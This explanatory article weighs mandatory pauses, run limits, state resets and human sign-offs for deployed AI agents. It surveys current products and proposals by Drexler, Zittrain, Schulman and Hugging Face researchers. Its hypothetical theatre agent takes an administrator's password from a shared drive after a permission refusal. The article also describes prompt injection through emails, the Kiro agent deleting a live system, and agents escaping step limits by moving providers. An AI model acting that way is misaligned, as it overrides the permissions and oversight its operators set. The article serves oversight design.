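# Should deployed AI agents face mandatory pauses, checkpoints and reviews?

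## What are pause, checkpoint and review cycles for AI agents?

Pause, checkpoint and review cycles are rules that interrupt an AI agent while it works. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, so it can take actions as well as write text. Some rules stop the agent after a set time, some clear its memory, and some make it wait until a person approves its next action. They apply to deployed agents, which already handle people's email, files, code or money. The concern is that an agent can go wrong early in a long task and continue for hours before anyone checks.

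Users have less to worry about with an ordinary chatbot than with an agent, because a chatbot only answers. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) contrasts a chatbot that can help word an email with an agent that can read a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

### How an agent works

Suppose a small theatre is changing its ticketing system. At nine on Monday morning, the box-office manager asks an agent to copy 12,000 subscriber records from the old database into the new one, merge the duplicates, and email everyone whose payment card has expired. The manager then goes back to selling tickets. The agent processes about 400 records an hour and finishes 32 hours later, at five on Tuesday afternoon.

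The agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a database itself, so an ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, does that for it. The harness sends the model the manager's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools (query a database, run a script, send an email). The model outputs a request to use one of them, for example to read the first 200 records. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back, and the model outputs its next request. This loop repeats thousands of times before Tuesday afternoon. It ends when the model produces a closing message instead of a tool request, or when the harness stops it.

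Most of the measures under debate change the harness, not the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build such systems, lists human approval gates as one dimension of harness design, alongside control of the loop and isolation of the agent from other systems. A timer in the harness works regardless of what the model writes, as long as the agent cannot alter the harness.

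The model keeps nothing from one turn of the loop to the next. It has only the text that the harness sends, and that text has a maximum length, called the context window. By Monday evening the theatre's records and tool results no longer fit. The harness then uses compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the work so far and the harness replaces the long record with that summary.

Compaction drops details, some of them important. Suppose the agent finds two records with the same surname and address, assumes they belong to one person, and makes a rule to merge any records that match on both. Its full history includes the two original records, which have different birth dates because they belong to a mother and her daughter. After compaction, only the rule remains, so the agent keeps applying it without the evidence that it is wrong.

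A finite context window also creates what Zhou and colleagues call a continuity problem. The usual remedy is persistent memory, meaning notes or records that an agent keeps and reads again in later runs. A run is the stretch of work between one human input and the next, and the theatre's job so far has been a single run of 32 hours. Zhou and colleagues write that persistent memory typically includes the user's preferences, earlier attempts at a task, resolved ambiguities, and facts about the field. The theatre's agent, for example, writes a note that subscribers hold one account per household. When the manager gives it another job in January, the harness loads the note at the start.

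Such notes become less reliable over time. OpenAI acknowledges that the memories its chatbot, ChatGPT, saves tend to become incorrect or irrelevant, and it uses a background process called "dreaming" to keep them current by drawing on past conversations. The theatre's note is a harder case because it was already wrong when the agent wrote it. A similar process would probably leave it unchanged unless a conversation contradicted it.

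### The four measures

A run limit caps the time, steps or money an agent can use in a run before it must stop. With a twelve-hour limit, the theatre's agent would halt at nine on Monday evening, having copied 4,800 records. The harness might then end the job or wait for the manager, depending on how it was set up, and the manager could restart the agent without reading any of its work. A run limit alone therefore doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the work, but it does limit the damage. Between eleven in the morning and nine at night, the agent can process at most 4,000 records under its bad rule.

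A state reset restarts the agent without its working record, its persistent memory, or both. If the harness wiped the working record at nine on Monday evening, the agent would begin again from the original request and a partly filled database, and it might well choose a better rule for people who share a surname. But if the reset spared the persistent memory, the note about households would still be there to mislead it. A reset also doesn't undo anything the agent has done outside its own state. The mother's and daughter's entries would stay merged, and the agent would have lost its record of how that happened.

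Sign-off is a person's approval, which the agent needs before it may continue. The manager might give it at a set time, such as before the agent carries on overnight, or for a particular act, such as sending a batch of emails. Of the four measures, only sign-off brings in human judgment, so its value depends on what the manager gets to see and how closely they look. The manager will almost certainly approve if the screen shows only "4,800 records copied, no errors", but might not if it shows twenty randomly chosen merged pairs with their birth dates.

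A limit on persistent memory restricts how much information an agent may carry from one run into later ones, what kind, or for how long. If the theatre deletes all notes after thirty days, the January job starts without the mistaken note on households, but also without the useful note that the old database writes the month before the day. The deletion doesn't change the job on Monday and Tuesday, because the error in that job was in the working record.

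### Two meanings of "checkpoint"

Engineers usually use "checkpoint" to mean a saved checkpoint, a stored copy of the work from which an agent can resume or to which somebody can roll it back. (In model training, the word means a stored copy of the model itself.) The theatre's harness might save one every hour, all night, with no person involved. If the server fails at half past two, the agent resumes from the two o'clock copy. In discussions of oversight, "checkpoint" more often means a sign-off, a point the agent cannot pass until somebody approves.

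With hourly copies but no sign-off, the theatre could recover from the merging error, but nobody would know it had happened. With a sign-off on Monday evening but no copies, the manager might spot the error but would then have to separate the merged subscribers by hand. With both, the manager can refuse approval and go back to the eleven o'clock copy, losing ten hours of the agent's work. This works only for things the theatre controls, so restoring a database does not recall an email that has already been sent.

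### What sets off a stop

Each of these measures needs a trigger. A scheduled stop comes after a set time or number of steps. An action-triggered stop comes before certain kinds of action, and a condition-triggered stop follows a warning sign, such as an alert from a monitor. Two more hypothetical mishaps with the theatre's agent show how these stops catch different problems.

At 3 a.m. on Tuesday, the new database rejects a batch of records because the agent's account lacks permission. The agent searches the shared drive, finds an administrator's password in an old document and logs in with it. At 4 p.m. that day, it emails 900 subscribers about expired cards, but some of the cards belong to someone else in the subscriber's household.

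Suppose the harness stops the agent for review every twelve hours, at nine in the evening and nine in the morning, and the manager spends a few minutes on each review. On Monday evening, the manager has a fair chance of discovering the merging rule, because the error is so widespread that a decent sample of the work would contain it. By then the rule has been in place for ten hours. On Tuesday morning, the manager will find the borrowed password in the log if they read far enough, six hours after the agent used it. The emails go out without review because the next stop is not until nine that night.

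If a rule required the agent to stop before emailing a customer, making a payment or deleting anything, the agent would halt at four on Tuesday with all 900 messages unsent. Some consumer products already stop for the user's approval in this way. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December 2026 announcement about its personal agents, describes a dot finding that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and starting a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT, also with the user's approval.

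The weakness of an action trigger is that somebody has to write the list of actions in advance. The theatre's agent merges records and opens documents all day, and stopping it before each one would make it useless. So the trigger misses both the merging rule and the search for a password. A careful person might have listed "logging in with new credentials", but many would not have thought of it.

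For the password, a condition is the better trigger. A trajectory monitor is an automated reviewer that assesses an agent's actions as a sequence rather than one by one. A refused request, a search of the shared drive and an administrator's login may each look routine, but in that order they look like an agent getting round a restriction, and a monitor could halt it even while everybody is asleep. The same monitor would quite likely pass the merges, because they are part of the job. It probably wouldn't flag the emails either, since the manager asked for them. A cruder condition might work better for the merges, such as halting the agent whenever it merges more than one record in twenty, but somebody would have to guess the normal rate beforehand.

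The trigger determines only when the agent stops. An alert could lead to a sign-off, a state reset or the end of the run, so a rule is incomplete unless it also specifies which measure follows.

### What "mandatory" can mean

A stop is mandatory for anyone who cannot disable it, so calling a stop mandatory means little without saying who imposes it and on whom.

A legal requirement would apply most broadly. A legislature could require every business to get a person's approval before an agent sends bulk messages, and the theatre would have to comply whichever agent it used. A model's developer could impose the same requirement through its software or terms of use, but only on its own customers. A platform, meaning the service on which an agent runs or through which it acts, could also impose it. For example, the theatre's email provider might refuse bulk messages from any agent until a person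 confirms them. Finally, the organisation that uses the agent could set the rule itself. If the theatre's director makes the rule, the box-office manager has to follow it, but the director can drop it the next day.

One company may fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops the models behind dots and also runs the service, where some controls are mandatory and others optional. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that sensitive jobs such as changing a password always stay with the user, which makes that stop mandatory in the sense used here. Custom Rules are optional, and let users require approval for particular actions or block them. OpenAI also sells companies a product called Presence, which it presents as a way to deploy agents that "take approved actions, and escalate" (OpenAI, 2026), and there the organisation would naturally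 write the rules.

Default settings are weaker than any of this, but they probably determine a good deal in practice. When dots appeared in September 2026, Keverenge reported that they stayed off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them. By December OpenAI listed them as enabled by default on that plan, so nobody inside the organisation has to decide to let the agents in any more.

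### Why the question has come up now

Agents have begun to work for long stretches, and some have no natural stopping point. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for jobs across several apps and files, can spend hours on one assignment, according to Keverenge. The AI developer Anthropic has measured how long agents run in practice, and OpenAI has reported on its own long-running model.

Personal agents went further by running continuously. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. A user gives Muse a goal, and it helps draw up a plan and then carries it out by itself, opening a browser, filling in forms and negotiating on the user's behalf. In an essay quoted by ABC News, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, looked forward to everyone having an agent at work "24/7". CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the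 US and Canada had set up Muse accounts after a month and a half.

OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. At first they came only with the more expensive plans, which cost individuals $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on December 2 the company extended them to its $20 plan and to Europe.

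Computing cost has acted as a crude run limit for agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that the early restriction was partly due to how much computing the agents need. That constraint is loosening. Forlini reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, its new GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much on harder everyday tasks as GPT-6 Astra, which powered dots at their launch. As agents become cheaper to run, cost will stop them less often, and stops will increasingly have to come from deliberate rules.

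The idea of a run also fits always-on agents poorly. The theatre's job had an end, when the manager would have looked at the result anyway. If the manager had asked the agent to keep the subscriber list tidy from then on, it would never have sent a closing message. OpenAI advertises similar "ongoing responsibilities" for dots, such as watching for apartments within a budget or looking for business leads as a company grows. A limit on time since the last human input may not help much either. Someone who messages an agent every evening about dinner starts a new run each time, but may go weeks without checking on its apartment search.

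Pausing training delays the development of new models, and delaying a release postpones their use, but neither stops agents built on existing models. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled its dots agents in September, less than a day after delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, which was already in service.

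## What limits and stops do deployed agents already have?

Most agents on sale in late 2026 already have some limits or stops. Limits on how long they run exist mainly to save computing time and money. Stops meant to prevent harm usually come before particular actions, such as a purchase, and in many products the customer can loosen them or turn them off.

### Run limits

GitHub, which hosts software projects, sets one of the strictest time limits. Its Copilot cloud agent works on programming tasks in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers. In June 2026, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, sessions could last at most 59 minutes, and customers could not extend them. GitHub advises splitting up longer tasks. By November, GitHub also ran the agent in a second kind of environment, cloud sandboxes, and mentioned the one-hour timeout only for sessions on GitHub Actions,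 its automation service.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets looser limits on Bedrock AgentCore, where companies host their own agents. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, as of November 2026, an agent's virtual machine shuts down by default after eight hours, or after 15 minutes if it is idle. These limits apply only to the machine, and the session can continue on a new one. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also lists an eight-hour cap on a single background job. The theatre would have to split its 32-hour job into four parts, but nobody would have to check the merged records between parts.

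AWS also offers a ready-made harness for AgentCore, so developers don't have to write the loop themselves. Barking Iguana's study guide, *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, lists the harness's default limits as 75 turns of the loop and one hour per request. The harness has no default cap on tokens, the fragments of text that developers use to measure and price a model's work.

Two of the best-known coding agents have no comparable limit built in. According to OpenAI's *Prompting* (as of May 2026), Codex works until the task is complete or the user cancels it. In April OpenAI added a goal mode, in which Codex loops until it judges that it has met the goal or until it uses up its token budget (Willison 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). When the budget runs out, the harness instructs the model to wrap up.

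Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has no default limit on turns (November 2026). For unattended runs, users can cap the number of turns or the spending in dollars. The dollar cap applies to each run separately, even within the same conversation, so a user who reaches a $5 cap and resumes with the same setting can spend another $5.

GitHub's command-line version of Copilot and its kit for developers who build their own agents have a similar option. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes the limit as a soft cap, because the model finishes any response already under way. If a person is present, Copilot then asks whether to raise the limit and carries on from where it stopped.

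Vibe Code Web, a coding agent that runs on the servers of its French developer, Mistral, launched with a time limit but few other controls. According to Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* (June 2026), a session ended after 24 hours, or after three hours of waiting for the user to answer a question. Users couldn't cancel or interrupt the agent, but Mistral planned to add those controls later, along with approvals for sensitive actions.

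The table gives the limits in force on the dates shown. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Product | Longest session or run | Idle timeout | Step or spending cap | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore, small virtual machines | 8 hours | 15 minutes by default | – | AWS, Nov. 2026 |
| AgentCore, larger "Instances" | 8 hours by default, up to 14 days | 15 minutes by default | – | AWS, Nov. 2026 |
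| AgentCore ready-made harness | 1 hour per request by default | – | 75 turns by default; optional token cap | Barking Iguana, undated |
| Copilot cloud agent | 59 minutes, fixed | – | – | GitHub, June 2026 |
| Copilot command line and developer kit | – | – | Optional soft spending cap | GitHub, July 2026 |
| Claude Code | – | – | Optional turn and dollar caps on unattended runs | Anthropic, Nov. 2026 |
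| Codex | Until done or cancelled | – | Optional token budget in goal mode | OpenAI, May 2026; Willison, April 2026 |
| Vibe Code Web | 24 hours | 3 hours, awaiting a reply | 2 sessions a day (free) or 100 (paid) | Mistral, June 2026 |

When makers explain these limits, they nearly always cite cost. AWS says its timeouts clean up idle sessions and keep agents from using machines indefinitely, and GitHub says its credit cap controls spending when nobody is watching. Such limits also contain damage, but their makers didn't choose the numbers by estimating how much harm an agent could do in eight hours.

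Providers have also raised their time limits as customers asked for longer jobs. Vercel, which rents out isolated environments for running code, increased its maximum session from 45 minutes to five hours, and then to 24 hours in 2026, when it named long-lived agents among the reasons. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that AWS introduced its 14-day option in August 2026 for agents that need to run continuously for several days. Regulators who relied on existing time limits would be relying on limits that companies relax when they hurt sales.

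### AWS's advice on long runs

AWS recommends more limits to customers than it sets by default. Its *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* recommends that developers write a specification for each long-running agent before deploying it. The specification sets a maximum duration, a token budget, a memory allocation and the conditions that should end the run. It also defines success, so that the agent has a way to finish.

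The guidance then calls for pauses after the agent has made a plan, after it has gathered information, and after each major phase. At each pause, a person or a system compares progress with the specification and decides whether to continue, change course or stop. If the work continues, the agent resumes from a saved checkpoint. In the theatre's case, a pause after planning could have given someone a chance to question the merging rule before the agent merged any records, rather than at nine in the evening.

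Developers also have to apply an agent's budget to any other agents it starts. If an agent with two hours left hands part of its job to five helpers, the helpers can keep working after the two hours are up unless the developer passes the limit on to them. AWS warns developers not to assume that limits are passed on automatically. It also advises them to enforce cost controls outside the agent's own loop, where they are more reliable.

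This is the closest current practice comes to the checkpoints that advocates of compulsory stops have in mind, but AWS's purpose is to avoid waste. It files the advice under sustainability and warns about agents that explore endlessly and waste computing time. AWS suggests that if workflows always pass their checkpoints, the specification is probably too tight and the developer should loosen it. That makes sense for a check on costs. But workflows would also pass a safety check for rare but serious errors almost every time, and a developer who removed the check for that reason could be making a mistake.

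### How a sign-off works

A sign-off takes more engineering than a timer, because the agent has to wait for a person and then continue correctly. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes how to build one. Suppose the theatre has adopted this approach, and the agent is about to email the 900 subscribers whose cards have expired.

Fixed rules first determine whether the action needs approval. As a baseline, AWS suggests letting an agent read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It advises against letting a language model that sees the same material as the agent decide whether approval is needed, since a hostile email could cause the model to label a dangerous action as harmless.

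The emails need approval, so the harness suspends the run. It saves the agent's state and issues a token, a unique code that identifies the suspended step. It also stores what the reviewer needs, including the proposed emails, the data behind them, the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences. An approval app notifies the box-office manager, who logs in, reads the request and accepts or refuses it. The app records who decided, when they received the request and when they answered. It sends the decision and the token back to the harness, and the run continues or ends.

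If the manager doesn't answer, the agent could wait forever. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the harness sends the request to a second reviewer or blocks the action.

AWS doesn't want every action to go through this process, because reviewers who have to approve everything stop paying attention. To reduce the load, a reviewer can approve a pattern once, and matching actions then go through unchecked. For example, the theatre's manager might allow the agent to email any subscriber a standard receipt. AWS advises making such permissions narrow and easy to revoke, and warns that permission for "all emails" would in effect end human review of the agent's emails.

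Coding agents use a simpler version, in which the user is usually the reviewer. OpenAI lets users choose whether Codex must ask before leaving its isolated workspace, using the network or running a command outside a trusted set. Claude Code also asks permission by default, but users can turn the prompts off or hand most of the decisions to an automated mode. For unattended runs, users can set Claude Code to block every action that would otherwise need permission.

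GitHub puts its main stop at the end of the work. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, Copilot's cloud agent makes changes on a separate branch, a copy of the project's code, and leaves a person to finalise them. By default, somebody also has to click a button before the project's automated workflows run on the agent's code. GitHub can let the agent work for an hour with few interruptions, probably because most of what it does remains a proposal until a person accepts it.

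### What can go wrong when a run resumes

Until recently, many systems handled an approval by keeping a network connection open and holding the half-finished action in one server's memory. If that server restarted while the reviewer was reading, the pending action could be lost. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) explains how a July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, deals with this. The tool's server replies that it needs input, sends an encoded record of its progress, and closes the connection. When the person answers, the agent's harness resends the request with the answer and the record, and any server can take over.

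Caldeira built a demonstration in which an agent asks to run a script that deletes a database table. The server cryptographically signs its record of the request, so nobody can change the database's name between the request and the approval. The server stops if the signature is wrong, the request no longer matches the record, or more than five minutes have passed.

The five-minute limit makes it harder to reuse an old approval, but it would be awkward for the theatre. If the manager is serving a customer, the request will expire and the agent will have to ask again. A longer limit is more convenient, but leaves more time for the facts to change. Suppose the agent asks at four on Tuesday afternoon to email 900 people about expired cards, and the manager approves on Wednesday morning. If 40 of those people updated their cards overnight, the manager will have approved an out-of-date list.

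A signature doesn't solve this, because it proves only that the request hasn't changed. In Caldeira's demonstration, it covers the script's name, the database's name and the time, but not the script's contents. If a colleague edited the file during those five minutes and kept the name, the approval would still be valid. A well-designed harness would recheck the important facts immediately before acting and request a new approval if they had changed.

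An agent may also repeat an action. Suppose the theatre's harness saves a checkpoint, the agent sends 500 of the 900 emails, and then the server fails. When the agent resumes from the checkpoint, it has no record of the 500 emails and sends them again. With payments, the same fault could charge people twice. The usual remedy is to give each action a unique number, so that the email or payment service can detect and ignore repeats. An expiry time alone doesn't help, because the second attempt may come within seconds.

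An agent can change between pausing and resuming. On AgentCore, each new machine loads the latest version of the developer's code, so an agent that pauses on Tuesday and gets a new machine on Wednesday may follow different instructions from those the reviewer had in mind.

Pausing an agent can also destroy its work. When a Vibe Code Web session timed out after three hours without a reply, Mistral deleted the environment, including any files the agent hadn't yet saved to GitHub. On AgentCore, a badly written pause can block the signal that tells AWS the agent is still running, and AWS then ends the session after 15 minutes. A law that required long-running agents to stop overnight for approval would need to specify what happens to unfinished work, or users would have a strong reason to approve quickly.

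An agent may also restart when nobody meant it to. Codex once had a version of this problem with paused goals. According to *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), these goals now stay paused when a user reopens a session, unless the user explicitly restarts them.

### Purchases, messages and logins

Consumer agents have asked for approval before important actions since early on. When OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, in 2025, it said the agent should seek approval before submitting an order or sending an email, Futurism reported. ChatGPT agent, which succeeded it that July, asked permission before "actions of consequence". It also handed the browser to users to enter passwords and payment details themselves, according to Futurism's *Double Agent*.

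The firmest rule now covers payments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that dots and the company's other agents can pay for things without seeing the user's card number, and that every purchase requires a security check. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint or a face scan. The wallet passes on a payment token instead of the card details. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the face scan applies to each purchase separately.

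This stop is well designed because the user sees a short list and a price, both easy to judge, and the agent can't supply the fingerprint. It may not last in this form, though. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchasing over time.

The rules for messages depend more on settings. In OpenAI's workspace agents, which companies build for their teams, sending an email or creating a calendar entry "can require approval", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, so companies can also choose not to require it. ChatGPT Work lets users approve important actions as it works. Users of dots choose what the agent may do by itself and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

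OpenAI limits what dots, its always-on agents, can do when nobody has given them a task. Reynar (2026) notes in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that during this background work, dots read a user's connected apps with tools that can't change anything. Reynar also quotes OpenAI's example of a dot that noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it once the user approved. Separating reading from acting seems sensible for an agent that never switches off, because it can work overnight while actions that affect other people wait for the user's approval. It wouldn't prevent every problem, since an agent that reads the wrong document can still give its user bad advice.

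### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published the Agents Rule of Two, a rule for deciding when an agent needs supervision. It addresses prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Meta lists three properties that make such an attack dangerous: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent may have any two of these within a session. If it needs all three, Meta says it should not operate autonomously and should at least be supervised, through a person's approval or another reliable check.

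Suppose the theatre's agent also answers subscribers' emails. It reads messages from strangers, can look up home addresses and can send replies, so it has all three properties. A stranger could send a message instructing it to email the entire subscriber list to an outsider. The theatre could take away its ability to send email, or have the manager approve each reply.

Meta also allows an agent to work without supervision if it starts a new session with a fresh context window. For example, the agent might read the day's emails in one session, without access to the database, and list the subscribers who want to change their seats. It could then make the changes in a new session, without the original emails in its context. The reset partly replaces a human reviewer, because it removes any hostile text in the emails instead of relying on someone to notice it.

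This fails if the agent copies the attacker's sentence into its list or its persistent memory. The safest handover would carry only narrowly defined data, such as subscriber numbers and seat numbers, which leaves little room for an instruction. Clearing the context window every few hours wouldn't give the same protection, because the agent might read a hostile email and act on it within a minute.

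Meta states that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. The rule would have allowed the theatre's original job, in which the agent copied records from one trusted database to another and merged a mother's record with her daughter's. So the rule gives a good reason to reset or supervise agents that handle strangers' text, but offers little guidance on how long an agent doing ordinary work should run.

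### Sign-off after an incident

Amazon is the best-known example of a company tightening approval after a failure involving an agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. Kiro deleted the environment to rebuild it, which interrupted one service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems.

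In March the newspaper reported that Amazon's retail business, after a series of outages, was adopting a broader rule that required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI assistance. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review had involved an AI tool, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. The peer review at AWS is better evidence because Amazon confirmed it. It is also an action-triggered stop. After Kiro deleted a live system, Amazon responded by controlling who could change live systems. A limit on how long Kiro could run would not have prevented the deletion if it happened early in the run.

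## Who wants such stops required, and who objects?

Amazon made its approval rule for its own engineers after an agent damaged one of its services. Others have proposed stops that would bind far more people. These proposals differ because their supporters worry about different things. The main opponents accept that people should be able to halt an agent, but object to rules on when it must stop or how a person must supervise it.

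### Bounded tasks

An early argument for limits concerned AI far more capable than any system available at the time. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even very powerful AI need not be an agent that runs indefinitely. Developers could build it as a collection of services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

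The argument depends on what AI theorists call instrumental goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring more resources, which help with almost any long-term aim. They would benefit a system that pursues an aim indefinitely, but a system optimised for one task with a deadline would do that task worse if it spent time on them. Greater intelligence doesn't change this, because developers can in principle apply any level of intelligence to any goal. The theatre's agent has no use for a bigger computing budget next year if its only job is to copy 12,000 records by Tuesday, but it might if its job were to keep the subscriber list tidy for ever.

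Drexler was partly describing how people already built AI and partly advising them to continue that way. The description is dated, since Meta and OpenAI now sell agents that never switch off. The advice may still be good, but limiting how long an agent runs isn't enough to follow it. If the theatre stops its list-tidying agent every night and restarts it every morning, the agent's goal is still open-ended. The limit has to be part of the task, so AWS's written specifications, which define what counts as finished, are closer to Drexler's idea than GitHub's 59-minute cut-off.

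Drexler also predicted that competition would give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Speed matters less in such decisions, the stakes are higher, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it. For tactical decisions, he expected the advantage of speed to tempt people to give up control despite the risks. Much of what agents do today, such as fixing code or answering email, is closer to tactical decisions, so Drexler's reasoning implies that companies will be under pressure to remove stops from it.

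### Agents that expire

OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggests scheduled stops as a remedy for accidents caused by agents that run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. The company deploying an agent could make it "time out" periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises it. The white paper gives this idea a single sentence, then warns that such measures make agents less useful. It also lets the developer, the deployer or the user set the limit, so the time-out is optional.

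The white paper has much more on stopping an agent at any moment, and it raises the possibility of requiring deployers to guarantee that a user can always shut an agent down in an orderly way, along with any other agents it has started. For example, if a user stops an agent that has invited two of five people to a meeting, a script prepared in advance could tell those two that the meeting may not happen. OpenAI also raises the idea of automatic shutdowns when risk indicators cross a threshold, like the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock markets. In its own products, OpenAI has since followed its advice on off switches more closely than its advice on time-outs. Users can pause a dot, but Codex has no time limit.

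Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has made a stronger case for having agents expire. He wrote "We Need to Control AI Agents Now" for *The Atlantic* in 2024 and discussed it that October on a Lawfare podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He worries about agents that people set going and then forget. Most services lapse when the customer stops paying, which creates a natural checkpoint and a trail back to a person. But somebody could pay for ten years of computing in advance and abandon the agent. Zittrain imagines a person spending $500 on an agent that harasses an enemy wherever they appear online and continues long after its owner has forgotten the grudge.

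Very simple programs have already gone wrong because no one was watching them. Zittrain recalls a used book on Amazon whose price reached about $2.4 million. Each day, one seller appeared to set its price 1% below its rival's, while the rival set its own about 30% above. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raise the price by nearly 29% a day. At that rate, a $20 book would pass $2 million in 46 days. A seller who checked weekly would see a price of about $117 at the first check and could fix the problem then.

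Zittrain proposes that an agent halt after a certain number of steps until a person revives it. The limit would resemble the one on internet packets, the small bundles in which data travels. Each packet carries a "time to live", which limits how many machines may pass it on. When the count runs out, the next machine discards the packet, so a misdirected one can't circle for ever. Some kinds of agent might get more steps than others. The allowance would be visible, so that a website could be wary of an agent arriving with a million steps.

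This would work well for forgotten agents but poorly against malicious owners. The machines that relay packets mostly belong to other people, and each one lowers the count, so the sender can't avoid the limit. An agent's harness often belongs to the person who started the agent, and someone paying for harassment would leave the limit out. Cloud companies and websites would have to enforce it instead. Capable agents might also escape a limit themselves by moving to another provider's computers and leaving their step counter behind. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* argues that today's most advanced systems may already have the abilities needed to sustain themselves independently.

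Expiry is also more disruptive for agents than for packets. A computer can resend a lost packet in a fraction of a second, but an agent halted halfway through a job may leave a database in a mess. Subscriptions, which Zittrain sees as a natural checkpoint, are a weak one for dots, because a card payment that renews every month doesn't show that anybody is supervising the agent.

### Schulman's leash

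In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk dated December 9, 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman raised concerns about what happens if AI does roughly what people intend and outperforms them at basically every job. Companies would then have strong economic reasons to let AI run things, because it decides faster and is easier to manage than staff. Armies and governments might do the same. People could lose control of their institutions without any agent malfunctioning, so neither a run limit nor a state reset would address the problem.

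Schulman proposed a "leash": before any consequential action, the AI must get approval from a person who understands the reasons for it and its pros and cons, and doesn't just click "OK". The AI might first have to teach the person the background, and perhaps quiz them on it. Somebody would have to define "consequential", but Schulman's examples were a large enough transaction and a decision that seriously affects someone, such as firing them. He admitted that "leash" is slightly the wrong word, since the model would enforce the limit on itself.

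He thought developers could start at once, and that the leash would be useful even for the weaker AI of 2023. An assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password is harder for a scammer to exploit. Consumer agents now ask before many such actions, but few of the approvals test whether the user understands what they are approving. The face scan in ChatGPT Wallet shows that the user is present and willing to pay, which is probably enough for buying a television but would be a poor way to approve firing someone.

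Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. He said people would press to get rid of it because it slows everything down. He worried more that regulators, once involved, would face pressure to stop AI from doing things it ought to be able to do. He said New York's subway trains still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them, and he could imagine every occupation seeking similar protection, which would eliminate many of AI's benefits.

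Another difficulty is that an agent that enforces its own limits has to recognise which actions are consequential, and the theatre's agent wouldn't have recognised that its merging rule was. The quiz also depends on the agent's account of the facts. Suppose the agent explains that records with the same surname and address are duplicates, then tests the box-office manager on that explanation. The manager could answer every question correctly and still approve merging the mother's record with her daughter's. To find the error, the manager would need evidence the agent hadn't selected, such as a random sample of the records.

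### Levels of autonomy

Four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face want developers not to build fully autonomous agents (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses among the tools its developers have provided and decides whether to continue. At the fifth, which the researchers call fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code.

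Mitchell and colleagues considered how giving agents more control affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. Agents become more helpful, but the risks to safety, privacy and security grow. Their most specific argument concerns security. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could find a way to do so that nobody foresaw. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

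The conclusion that risk rises with autonomy is plausible, but the researchers based it on product descriptions, news and earlier research, and didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their boundary is also hard to apply. Codex and Claude Code routinely write and run new code, which suggests they belong at the fifth level, full autonomy. But the paper defines that level as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and these agents often work in an isolated workspace with restricted permissions.

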